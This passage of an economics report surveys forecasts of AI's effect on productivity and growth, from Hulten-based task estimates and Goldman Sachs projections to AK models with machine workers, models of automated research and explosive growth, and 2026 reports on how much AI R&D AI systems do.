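
Adding up savings on individual tasks can overstate the gain because tasks depend on each other. A lawyer who drafts documents twice as fast still needs client meetings and court dates, as the blog *AI Economics* (2026) points out.

### Goldman Sachs: an estimate and a forecast

Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani at Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could eventually automate about 25% of work tasks in advanced economies and 10 to 20% in emerging ones. If firms adopt AI widely over ten years, US labour productivity would grow 1.5 percentage points a year faster and end up about 15% higher.

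Part of the gap with Acemoglu comes from the share of tasks affected. Raising that share from 4.6% to 25% increases Acemoglu's TFP gain from 0.7% to 3.9%, and the GDP gain to about 6%. Goldman's economists attribute the rest of the gap to what happens to the workers. They expect many of those whose tasks AI automates to move to new tasks, where they add to output again.

But the bank's GDP forecast includes only part of the 1.5 points. By 2034 AI adds 0.4 points to US growth, 0.3 in other developed markets and 0.2 in the more advanced emerging ones. Briggs and Kodnani explain that ordinary growth forecasts already include technical progress, much of it from computing, so adding the whole gain would count some of it twice. They also note that productivity growth has been slowing and might have slowed further without AI.

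Goldman Sachs' more recent *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) forecasts that US labour productivity will grow by 1.7% a year until 2029 and 1.9% a year in the early 2030s, and that potential GDP growth will rise from 2.1% to 2.3%. That 0.2-point increase is much closer to Arnon's numbers than to the 1.5 points that people often quote from Goldman.

Goldman Sachs has not found much effect of AI on productivity so far. In early 2026, its economist Ronnie Walker found no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the whole economy, though companies reported median gains of around 30% in two specific uses (Fortune, 2026). The bank's *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026) put AI's net contribution to measured US growth at about 0.1 percentage points in September.

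| Forecast | Country | Measure | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | United States | TFP | 0.06 to 0.07 points |
| Arnon, Penn Wharton | United States | TFP and GDP | about 0.15 points to 2035 |
| Aghion and Bunel | Advanced economies | TFP | 0.68 points (0.07 to 1.24) |
| OECD, 2025 | United States, United Kingdom | Labour productivity | 0.4 to 1.3 points |
| OECD, 2025 | Italy, Japan | Labour productivity | 0.2 to 0.8 points |
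| Goldman Sachs, estimate with wide adoption | United States | Labour productivity | 1.5 points |
| Goldman Sachs, forecast | United States | GDP | 0.4 points by 2034 |

Gains in TFP and gains in labour productivity are not directly comparable. In the OECD's work, a TFP gain raises labour productivity by about one and a half times as much, because capital grows too. On that basis, Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points of TFP would be about 1 point of labour productivity, in the upper half of the OECD's range for the United States.

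### Why growth returns to its old rate

The formula compares an economy at today's costs with the same economy at lower costs. It includes nothing that would keep output rising after firms have adopted AI, so the result is a one-time increase in the level of output.

Arnon's projection shows this clearly because it runs to 2075. AI adds 0.01 points to US TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027, 0.18 in 2030 and 0.2 at the peak in 2032. The contribution falls to about 0.1 points by the end of the 2030s. Just under 0.04 points is permanent, because the industries that use AI most also tend to have faster productivity growth, and AI makes them a larger share of the economy.

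Aghion and Bunel expect the same pattern, based on history. During the spread of electricity in Europe, labour productivity growth rose from 1.8% a year before the First World War to 3.1% between 1921 and 1932. In the United States, it rose from 1.4% to 2.2% with the spread of computers and the internet. If AI is similar, it should add between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points a year for a decade. After both booms, growth fell below its earlier rate, to 1.4% in Europe and 1.0% in the United States. The Depression and the 2008 financial crisis surely contributed to those falls, so these figures do not show how much growth falls when a technology has finished spreading.

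A forecast to 2050 has to spread the gain over the whole period. If Goldman's 15% arrived in full by 2050 and nothing followed, it would add just under 0.6 percentage points a year to growth on average from 2026. Arnon's estimate would add a little over 0.1 points, and Acemoglu's 1.1% of GDP about 0.05. Even if the whole world gained as much as Goldman expects for the United States, which is unlikely, world growth per person would rise only from the OECD's baseline average of about 1.6% a year to about 2.2%.

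These numbers are small partly because the method mostly fixes AI's abilities near the level of the systems tested in the experiments, such as GPT-3.5 and early versions of GitHub Copilot. Falling computing costs and Arnon's rising savings loosen this assumption only a little. A ten-year forecast also ends well before 2050, so it leaves out any later improvement.

The formula also leaves out new products. Applied to electricity in 1900, it would have counted cheaper lighting and factory power, but not radios or washing machines. Acemoglu's theory allows for some of these gains. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the four ways AI can raise productivity in the theory. The 0.7% figure covers two of them, automating more tasks and helping people with the tasks they keep. It omits new tasks and further improvements to work that machines already do.

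Research may be the most important omission. Aghion and Bunel say that AI could permanently raise the growth rate by helping to produce ideas, but they treat this effect separately and say its size is hard to estimate. They therefore suggest that 0.68 points may be a lower bound, although the control of data and computing power by a few large firms could reduce the gain.

### Putting human-level AI into the formula

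None of these forecasts assumes human-level AI. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), who made the OECD estimates, mention it only as one extreme of an uncertain future. Goldman's 2025 forecast lists it among the risks that could make growth higher than expected. The formula can still represent human-level AI with higher inputs.

If all work is exposed and firms use AI for all of it, a labour saving of 27% gives a TFP gain of 0.27 × 0.57 = 15%. If AI also does the work almost for free, the saving approaches 100% and the gain approaches 57%. Output would roughly double once capital caught up. A doubling spread over 24 years adds about 3 percentage points a year to growth. So even with free labour, the formula gives growth far below the explosive kind, in which output doubles every 2.6 years.

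This limit comes from applying a rule for small changes to a very large one. The theorem multiplies the saving by labour's pre-AI share of costs. When the saving is large, that share changes, and the gain depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, which is not in the formula. The table below shows how much more the economy could produce for the same total cost if the saving applied to all labour, at 57% of total cost, and the price of capital stayed the same.

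| Saving on all labour | Hulten's formula | Fixed proportions (elasticity 0) | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.57% | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| 27% | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| 50% | 29% | 40% | 48% |
| 90% | 51% | 105% | 272% |
| 99% | 56% | 130% | 1,280% |

The three columns agree at a saving of 1% and are still close at 27%. The formula is therefore adequate for the savings that Acemoglu and the OECD consider, and critics who expect more from AI in the next few years should dispute the inputs rather than the formula. At a saving of 99%, the last column is more than twenty times the first. The OECD's own long-run production function uses an elasticity of 1, so this is not an unusual assumption.

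A more basic problem is that Hulten's theorem counts extra labour as an input and not as a gain in productivity, so the formula leaves out growth from adding machine workers. Suppose AI could do every task but cost exactly as much as the people it replaced. The formula's gain would be zero because there would be no saving. Yet that economy could build more machine workers every year, while new workers today have to be born and grow up.

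## Growth when machines can replace workers

A machine that can do a person's job is a kind of capital, so an economy can get more workers by investing. In the standard production function, this lets growth continue without new inventions, when it would otherwise fade. The growth rate depends on what the machines cost and how much the economy saves. With today's saving rate and ratio of output to capital, it is only about 3% a year.

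### Why investment alone stops working

Take the OECD's production function and keep the number of workers and their efficiency constant. The economy invests a share *s* of its output each year, while a share *d* of its capital wears out:

Growth of capital = *sY*/*K* − *d*

Suppose *s* is 25%, output is a third of the capital stock, and *d* is 5%. Capital then grows by 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05 = 3.3%. Output grows by only 1.1%, because the exponent on capital is 0.33. Since capital has grown faster than output, output per unit of capital falls the next year, and growth slows.

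Growth stops when the ratio of output to capital has fallen to one fifth, because saving then only replaces capital that wears out. Output per worker ends up 29% higher than at the start, but this gain takes decades and does not permanently raise the growth rate.

### Machines that build machines

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review what economic theory implies if machines can do this work. Trammell and Korinek revised the review in September 2025 and published it in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. Their simplest case makes machines and people perfect substitutes:

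*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

Here *A* is what a unit of capital produces in a year, and *BL* is what people produce. If machines can make machines, *A* is also the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. As capital accumulates, people's contribution becomes negligible and *Y* = *AK*. Output per unit of capital no longer falls, so growth settles at

*g* = *sA* − *d*

Economists call this an AK model, a type of growth theory that dates from the 1980s, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*.

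With the same numbers as before, growth is again 3.3% a year, but now it lasts. If population grows by 0.5% a year, output per person grows by 2.8%, near the top of the range of baselines without AI. Much faster growth requires a higher *A* or more saving. A machine's rough payback time is 1/*A* years, the time it takes to produce output worth its own price. The table shows growth in total output with 5% depreciation.

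| Saving rate | Payback in 3 years (*A* = 1/3) | 2 years (*A* = 0.5) | 1 year (*A* = 1) | 8 months (*A* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.3% | 7.5% | 20% | 32.5% |
| 40% | 8.3% | 15% | 35% | 55% |
| 60% | 15% | 25% | 55% | 85% |

At a saving rate of 25%, the economy can grow 20% a year only if machines earn back their cost within a year, and 30% a year only if they do so in under nine months. If the machines were computers that lost 20% of their value each year, every figure in the table would be another 15 percentage points lower.

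The saving rate could change too. Trammell and Korinek point out that the return on capital would equal *A*, far above today's interest rates, and that people might respond by saving more or less. Income would also move from workers to owners of capital, who tend to save a larger share of their income. But if retirees own most of the capital, they may prefer to spend it.

*A* could also rise, because once labour no longer limits output, companies gain most from machines that produce more for their price. If *A* began at 1/3 in 2026 and rose by 2% a year, growth would rise from 3.3% to 8.4% by 2050. If *A* rose by 5% a year, growth would reach 22%. How quickly growth accelerates depends mainly on how fast technology improves, including through research done by machines.

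Machines could also drive growth without replacing people in every kind of work. In one of the review's special cases, machines build machines without human help, but making consumer goods still takes people. If capital has a one-third share in making those goods and grows by 20% a year, consumption grows by about 7% a year.

### How easily machines must replace people

Perfect substitution is an extreme assumption. Trammell and Korinek judge that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is no higher than 1 today. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, cite a plausible US range of 0.45 to 0.87.

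The table below shows how much the elasticity matters when capital grows but the number of workers and technology stay the same. Capital initially earns 40% of income.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the capital | Output with 100 times the capital | Output per unit of capital in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 1.7 times | falls to zero |
| 1 | 2.5 times | 6.3 times | falls to zero |
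| 2 | 3.5 times | 21 times | 16% of today's |
| Infinite | 4.6 times | 41 times | 40% of today's |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.5, no amount of capital can raise output by more than two-thirds. If it is above 1, output per unit of capital eventually levels off, so investment alone can in principle sustain growth.

But an elasticity above 1 isn't enough to sustain growth. If output is a third of capital today, it falls to 13% of capital in the long run even with perfect substitution. Saving a quarter of that output would not replace the 5% of capital lost to depreciation each year, so growth stops. The 3.3% growth rate above depends on the assumption that machines alone produce as much per unit of capital as machines and people together do today. Fast growth therefore requires machines that can replace workers and also produce enough relative to their cost.

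The elasticity also determines labour's share of income. Trammell and Korinek (2020), a longer early version of the review, compares food with factory goods. Little can replace food, so people spent more of their income on it when it was scarce. Factory goods can replace handmade ones, so people spent more of their income on factory goods as these became plentiful. Likewise, if machines can easily replace workers and become plentiful, nearly all income goes to the machines' owners.

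If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is above 1 but finite, wages can still rise quickly even as labour's share of income approaches zero, because plentiful machines make each worker somewhat more productive.

### What a machine worker can cost

Rising wages eventually make even expensive machines worthwhile. Suppose a robot that can do any job costs $1 million, and other machines earn 11% of their price a year before subtracting wear. The robot is worth buying once it saves $110,000 a year in wages. If wages start at $60,000 and rise 2% a year, that takes about 31 years, even if robots never get cheaper. At half the price, the robot would be worth buying now. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation will probably come at some point if it is possible at any price, but this argument alone is no reason to expect it before 2050.

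Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how cheap an AI worker must be for world output to grow by more than 30% a year. Their model has constant technology, and the economy divides its investment between AI workers and other capital. The highest cost per AI worker that allows such growth is

$150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

The cost limit is about $15,000 at a saving rate of 20%, $21,000 at 25% and $40,000 at 40%. The paper's estimate of the actual cost is about $15,000, right at the limit for a saving rate of 20%. This estimate uses 2023 hardware prices and assumes that a human brain performs roughly 10^15 operations per second.

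That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If matching a brain takes 10^16 operations per second, the cost is $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. But Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that hardware prices halve about every 2.5 years, which would cut them tenfold in a little over eight years. More efficient software would lower the cost further.

Physical work is a bigger problem for the calculation, because the $15,000 does not include a robot. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots at around $100,000 each. If every AI worker needed one at that price, the economy would have to save more than 80% of its output to grow by 30% a year, so growth that fast would depend on much cheaper robots.

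*Taking AGI Literally*, a 2026 draft essay by Cunningham, leaves out the cost of AI workers. It assumes that the United States starts with 100 million AI systems, each equivalent to one person, and that their number doubles every year. Under the essay's production function, with a labour share of two-thirds, doubling effective labour raises GDP by 59%, though Cunningham estimates the increase at a third. Annual GDP growth is lower at first, while people are still a large part of the workforce, and approaches 100% if capital grows as fast as the workforce. These rates follow almost directly from the assumption that the workforce doubles every year.

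### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) is an early calculation of this kind. In its model, world output depends on labour, computers and other capital. Labour includes people and machines intelligent enough to do their jobs. The price of computers halves every two years. Intelligent machines are at first too expensive to build, but eventually they become cheap enough to compete with people, and investors build as many as are profitable.

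Before that point, growth is

(*a* + 0.25*n* + 0.02*p*) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02)

where *a* is the growth of general technology (1% a year), *n* is population growth (1.5%) and *p* is the fall in computer prices (34.7% a year, compounded continuously). The weights on labour, computers and other capital are 0.25, 0.02 and 0.5. The result is 4.3% a year.

Once machines can do people's jobs, the weight on labour moves to computers:

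(*a* + 0.27*p*) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27)

This gives output growth of 45% a year, also compounded continuously, so output rises by 57% over a full year and doubles every 18 months. Growth per person goes from 2.8% to 43.5% a year, and at the higher rate output per person rises by about 54% over a full year.

Nearly all of the increase comes from the fall in computer prices. If computer prices stayed constant, the formulas would give growth of 2.9% before intelligent machines and 4.3% after. If prices halved every five years instead of every two, growth with intelligent machines would be 21%. The model extends a rate of improvement that applied to 2% of production to 27% of it, so the forecast depends on the cost of a machine worker continuing to fall as fast as the cost of a computer did.

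Hanson calls these values conservative, but the model assumes no depreciation and that new machines are ready for use immediately. If some jobs, with a weight of 0.05, always go to people, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. Raising all the weights by 20% cuts the doubling time to less than six months.

Growth is even more sensitive to the weights on human labour and computers in a version of the model where technology improves with production experience. Moving less than one percentage point of the weight from human labour to computers shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. The model gives a good reason to expect much faster growth if machine workers keep getting cheaper, but not to trust a particular rate.

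### Automation in 20 years or in five

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model an economy as machines take over its work, with AGI (artificial general intelligence) meaning AI that can do every task people can. They divide work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, measured by the computation a machine needs. Walking over uneven ground, for example, takes much more computation than adding numbers. Each year machines become able to do more complex tasks, and people do the rest.

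At first, automation raises wages, because people concentrate on the remaining tasks and machines supply more of everything else. Eventually, too few tasks remain that only people can do, and labour stops being scarce. Some people then do the same tasks as machines, and a unit of labour earns only as much as a unit of capital. In the simulations, machines can do 61% of tasks at the start, and with the initial amount of capital, labour stops being scarce at 82%. More capital per person raises that threshold, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation.

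| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Growth of output per year | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | shrink by 1% a year, never run out | about 2% | keep rising |
| Full automation in 20 years | none after 20 years | 18% in the long run | rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Full automation in five years | none after five years | the same long-run rate, with an earlier take-off | collapse after about three years |
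| Fast automation, then slow | many disappear quickly, some always remain | not stated | collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Population is constant in the model, so these growth rates are also rates per person. The business-as-usual case resembles the past century in advanced countries, so the results apply to those countries rather than to the world as a whole.

The 18% comes from the formula *sA* − *d*, where *s* is the saving rate and *d* is depreciation. Korinek and Suh set *A* at 0.5 and *d* at 10%, and households in their model choose to save 56% of output in the long run, so growth is 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.18. Before automation, saving about a quarter of output is enough for growth of 2%. If people continued to save a quarter after full automation, growth would be only 2.5%. If they saved 40%, as Erdil and Besiroglu say some East Asian countries have done, it would be 10%.

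The model's households save so much because capital earns 40% a year after depreciation and they plan for an infinite future. Real people might save more than they do now at that return, but a 56% saving rate is a strong assumption, and most of the 18% growth depends on it.

With the initial capital stock, automating every task overnight would raise output by only 31%. The rest of the growth comes from building more machines, which takes time. Suppose automation begins in 2026, and growth is 2% a year until automation is complete and 18% afterwards. Growth to 2050 then averages about 4.5% a year if automation takes 20 years, and about 14.5% if it takes five. These averages are somewhat low, because growth would start to rise before automation was complete.

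If some tasks always remain for people, the set of those tasks eventually shrinks by 1% a year, as it does under business as usual, so long-run growth should return to about 2%. The difference between 2% and 18% growth therefore depends on whether people keep a small, slowly shrinking set of tasks that machines cannot do or that society reserves for people, such as judging court cases.

Wages end up about 64% below their starting level under full automation. Output per person would grow at a record rate while anyone living on wages alone became poorer. Wages could recover if machines also sped up technical progress, because that would raise *A*.

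*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, models fast growth without full automation. In its extreme scenario for the United States, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP growth reaches 15% a year and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Most of this growth comes from automating a large amount of work in a few years, so it could still be a one-time rise in the level of GDP rather than a lasting increase in its growth rate. The scenario leaves out advances in robots and ends in 2030, so it gives no growth rate for the following two decades.

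### When land is in fixed supply

Machines also need land and minerals, which investment cannot multiply as it can machines. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income going to natural resources at under 5%. If this share stays at 5% and machines replace all labour, long-run output growth equals total factor productivity growth divided by 0.05. Productivity growth of 1% a year then supports output growth of 20% a year. With capital's share at a third, as in the standard production function, the same productivity growth supports output growth of only 1.5%.

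But even if such models are right, their long-run growth rates can be a poor guide to growth between now and 2050, because the economy can take a very long time to reach them. Suppose the economy saves 25% of output, depreciation is 5% a year, and output is a third of capital in 2026. Output per unit of capital would have to rise to about three times its 2026 level before the economy could grow by 20% a year. Growth would be about 4% at first and still a little under 6% in 2050.

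### Why AI workers raise output per person

AI workers add to output but not to population. If 100 people produce 100 units and then build 100 machines that work as well as they do, output per person doubles. It would not change if 100 equally productive people joined them instead.

In Roodman's data, output per person did not double between 10,000 BCE and 1820. If the population had stayed constant, the same growth in total output would have raised output per person more than 400-fold.

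Hanson's model shows how much depends on who counts as a person. The rates below are for the world and compound continuously.

| | Before machine intelligence | After |
|---|---|---|
| World output | 4.3% | 45% |
| Human population | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| People and intelligent machines together | 1.5% | 80% |
| Output per person | 2.8% | 43.5% |
| Output per person or intelligent machine | 2.8% | −35% |

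Wages fall at the same rate as output per worker, counting both humans and machines as workers. People as a group can still become rich very quickly if they keep a constant share of the capital, though the model does not guarantee that they will.

Erdil and Besiroglu raise a difficulty with counting all of this output as growth per person. If population doubles, the economy can make twice as much of what it already makes, but if only the number of machines doubles, each person has to consume twice as much, which may require better goods as well as more of them. They reply that rich people already consume far more than average with existing technology, and that raising everyone in a country to the living standards of its wealthiest residents would multiply GDP many times over. They still expect explosive growth to be significantly harder if AI does not speed up research.

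GDP also includes the machines an economy builds. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, investment rises from about a quarter of output to 56%, so consumption falls from roughly three-quarters to 44%. During that shift, GDP per person would grow faster than consumption per person.

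## Growth when machines do the research

If machines take over production but technology improves no faster than before, growth settles at a new rate. The rate keeps rising only if technology improves faster and faster. That has not happened in the leading economies for more than a century, because each advance has taken more research than the last. AI could supply the extra research. On the best available estimates, growth would start to accelerate once AI did a fairly small share of all tasks, but those estimates don't include a date.

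### Why steady growth has needed more researchers

Most forecasts of this kind build on a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains its central equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *A* is the level of technology (not output per machine, as in the AK model), *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is how productive each one is. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If it is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The exponent *β* measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as technology advances.

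Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology, *δL*^*λ*/*A*^*β*. This stays constant only if the top of the fraction grows as fast as the bottom, which means that

growth of technology = growth in the number of researchers / *b*

where *b* = *β*/*λ*. If *b* is 3, the number of researchers has to grow by 3% a year to keep technology growing by 1%. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Research inside the model produces the growth, but it lasts only while something outside the model, usually population growth, keeps adding researchers. If their number stopped rising when technology was growing by 1% a year, with *λ* = 1 and *β* = 3.1, growth would halve in about 32 years.

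In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared research effort with results in fields from farming to semiconductors, and found that steady progress took ever more effort. Doubling the density of computer chips came to require 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which means research effort grew by about 7% a year over four decades. Chip density grew by about 35% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a *b* of about 0.2 for chips, compared with about 3.1 for the US economy as a whole. By this measure, chips still gave an unusually good return on research, even though they needed many more researchers.

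### AI that improves its own software

The simplest feedback loop needs only software. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software and runs on a fixed stock of chips. The number of AI researchers is then the amount of computing power, *C*, times the efficiency of the software, *A*. Putting *L* = *CA* into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^*λ* × *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

Progress accelerates if the exponent on *A* is above 1, which happens when *λ* is larger than *β* (*b* is below 1). Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers, and in this case the extra researchers more than make up for ideas being harder to find.

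For AI software, *b* seems to be close to the threshold of 1. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that research effort and software efficiency have both tripled each year. When efficiency triples, the same performance takes a third as much computing power as the year before. But the estimates of efficiency growth that they collect range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table shows the values of *b* that these estimates imply if research effort triples each year.

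| Growth in software efficiency per year | *b* for software | Does software research alone accelerate? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 2.7 | no |
| 2.5-fold (largest models) | 1.2 | no |
| Threefold | 1.0 | exactly at the threshold |
| Tenfold | 0.5 | yes |

The figures for small and large models come from the same study, which found that better algorithms help more when developers also use more computing power. If that is right, an AI that improves its software on a fixed stock of chips would gain less than the historical record suggests. Research effort is also hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much AI companies spend running AI for their own research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

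### Adding hardware, other research and output

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds three loops to the software loop. AI can help design better chips, do research that raises productivity in the rest of the economy, and produce goods and services whose sale pays for more chips. Two of the paper's four authors, Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek, had looked at some of these loops separately in earlier work on explosive growth and automation.

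The amount of AI labour in the model depends on three things: the efficiency of the software, the computing power that a dollar buys, and the number of dollars spent. Let *f* be the share of tasks that AI does in each part of the economy, and suppose AI labour rises by 1%. In the long run:

- Software efficiency rises by *f*S/*b*S per cent.
- The computing power that a dollar buys rises by *f*H/*b*H per cent.
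- Output rises by *f*Y per cent because AI does some of the work of production.
- Output rises by a further *f*A/((1 − *a*)*b*A) per cent because general research improves technology. The labour share, 1 − *a*, appears here because better technology also leads companies to invest more.

If spending on chips keeps pace with output, all four effects add to AI labour. The first 1% therefore leads to a further rise equal to their sum, which leads to another, and so on. When the sum is 0.5, these rounds eventually double the initial rise, and when it is 0.9 they multiply it by ten. When it is above 1, each round is larger than the one before, and growth accelerates without limit. The condition is

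*f*Y + *f*S/*b*S + *f*H/*b*H + *f*A/((1 − *a*)*b*A) > 1

Davidson and colleagues use a *b* of about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research. With a labour share of 60%, the condition becomes

*f*Y + *f*S + 5*f*H + 0.54*f*A > 1

| Where AI does the tasks | Share of tasks needed for growth to accelerate |
|---|---|
| Everywhere equally | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
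| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software research only | more than 100% |
| Production only | more than 100% |
| General research only | more than 100% |

The production row agrees with the AK model. When machines do all the work of production and nothing else changes, the sum is 1, so growth continues at a constant rate.

Hardware research has by far the largest effect. According to the formula, automating 1% of it has the same effect as automating 5% of production. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, puts the ratio at about ten. The 13% threshold therefore depends mainly on research continuing to improve chips as effectively as it has since the 1970s. If chips became as hard to improve as software, with a *b* of 1, the threshold would rise to 28%. The uncertainty about software matters much less. Across the range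 in the earlier table, from 1.5-fold to tenfold growth in efficiency, the threshold moves only between about 14% and 12%.

Growth would rise well before that point. In the model, automating 8% of tasks everywhere is enough to double the long-run growth rate of output. In the world economy, this would raise total growth from 2.9% to 5.8% a year, and growth per person from about 2% to about 5%. Automating another 5% of tasks would then make the growth rate keep rising.

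These thresholds are surprisingly low, partly because the model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, so slow progress on the tasks left to people never holds back the rest. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important but argue that fast enough automation could overcome them.

### A singularity in six years

The condition shows whether growth will accelerate, but not when it will become fast, so Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI. In the simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other part of the economy, and output becomes infinite within six years.

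With the values above, the sum in this scenario is 1 for software plus 0.33 for everything else, of which hardware research accounts for 0.25. If AI did all software research but nothing elsewhere, the sum would be exactly 1, and there would be no singularity. The result therefore also depends on AI doing a little of the work of designing chips. The calculation leaves out bottlenecks. The six years start when AI takes over all software research, which could be in 2028 or in 2045.

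Close to the threshold, acceleration can be extremely slow. In the software loop alone, with *λ* = 1 and efficiency tripling each year at the start, efficiency becomes infinite after about nine years if *β* is 0.9, but after 91 years if *β* is 0.99. No existing estimate is precise enough to distinguish between these two values, yet they would lead to very different forecasts for 2050. Davidson and colleagues note that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach a singularity.

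An ordinary economy also starts out growing much more slowly than AI software. With the same *β* of 0.9 and initial growth of 3% a year, the singularity would be more than 300 years away. The simulation gives such an early date largely because some of its inputs were already growing very quickly.

Ord doubts that a literal singularity is possible. The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but in practice a developer has to design, train and test each new AI system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. Infinite progress by a finite date requires infinitely many generations, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero.

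Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, computers do the research that makes computers faster. Their speed first doubles in two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, speed eventually doubles every three months, which is a 16-fold rise each year, but never becomes infinite.

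This objection matters more for the mathematics than for a growth forecast. Progress could still be faster than exponential if each generation improved on the last by a larger factor, and even a steady 16-fold improvement a year is far beyond anything in economic history. Ord expects some limit to stop a real acceleration before the singularity date. Income in 2050 would depend on how far the acceleration had gone by then, which neither the condition nor the six-year simulation can show.

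### How many researchers can work at once

Jones's equation allows for duplicated effort, but only in a mild form. With *λ* at 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, and a million times as many make progress a thousand times as fast. The equation sets no limit on how fast progress can become as researchers are added.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible. Engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity could not do it in ten minutes, however many joined the team, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Better tools can shorten the process. For example, an accurate simulation of the production line would let many engineers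 test ideas at the same time.

AI research has similar limits. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but do not make each run shorter. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine their findings.

In Trammell's model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the technology for dividing it up. If that technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual results hold. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, growth still accelerates, but less quickly. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research could raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

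Nobody knows which case applies. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so historical data contain little information about the other limit. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, and measuring the group size at which extra agents stop helping. He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and points out that AI researchers could share code and results without years of training. That might let them work together in far larger groups than people can, but it would be a one-time gain.

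*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the related criticism that the standard model assumes enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Under that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. More efficient software makes AI researchers cheaper and more numerous, but it may not enable them to do tasks they couldn't do before.

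Ord draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same gap in the models: their results may be too low, because they include only gains in efficiency and AI could also become more intelligent. Both points seem right, since a model that counts researchers will overstate progress as long as AI cannot do the hardest parts of the work, but may understate it once AI does them better than people.

### How much AI research machines do in 2026

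Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and states that "we are not there yet." In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

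The 26% can't be put directly into Davidson and colleagues' condition, because it covers work that AI led under supervision at one company, and the condition uses the share of tasks that AI does across the whole field. If AI did 26% of software research everywhere and no other tasks, the sum would be 0.26. Growth would accelerate only if AI also did about 11% of the tasks in hardware research, general research and production. The rise in the share over six months is probably more informative than its level.

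Research doesn't speed up in proportion to the amount of work AI leads. Anthropic's August risk report described AI as making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). The next month Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads development of the lab's Gemini models, seemed to give a different account when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

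The difference is partly one of definition. The News International uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than Anthropic's definition requires. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that Kavukcuoglu had also said AI agents control some of the lab's computing power and run experiments for the next Gemini model, but that full recursive self-improvement was still far away. Faster releases could come from more computing power or more staff, so they are weak evidence that research itself has accelerated.

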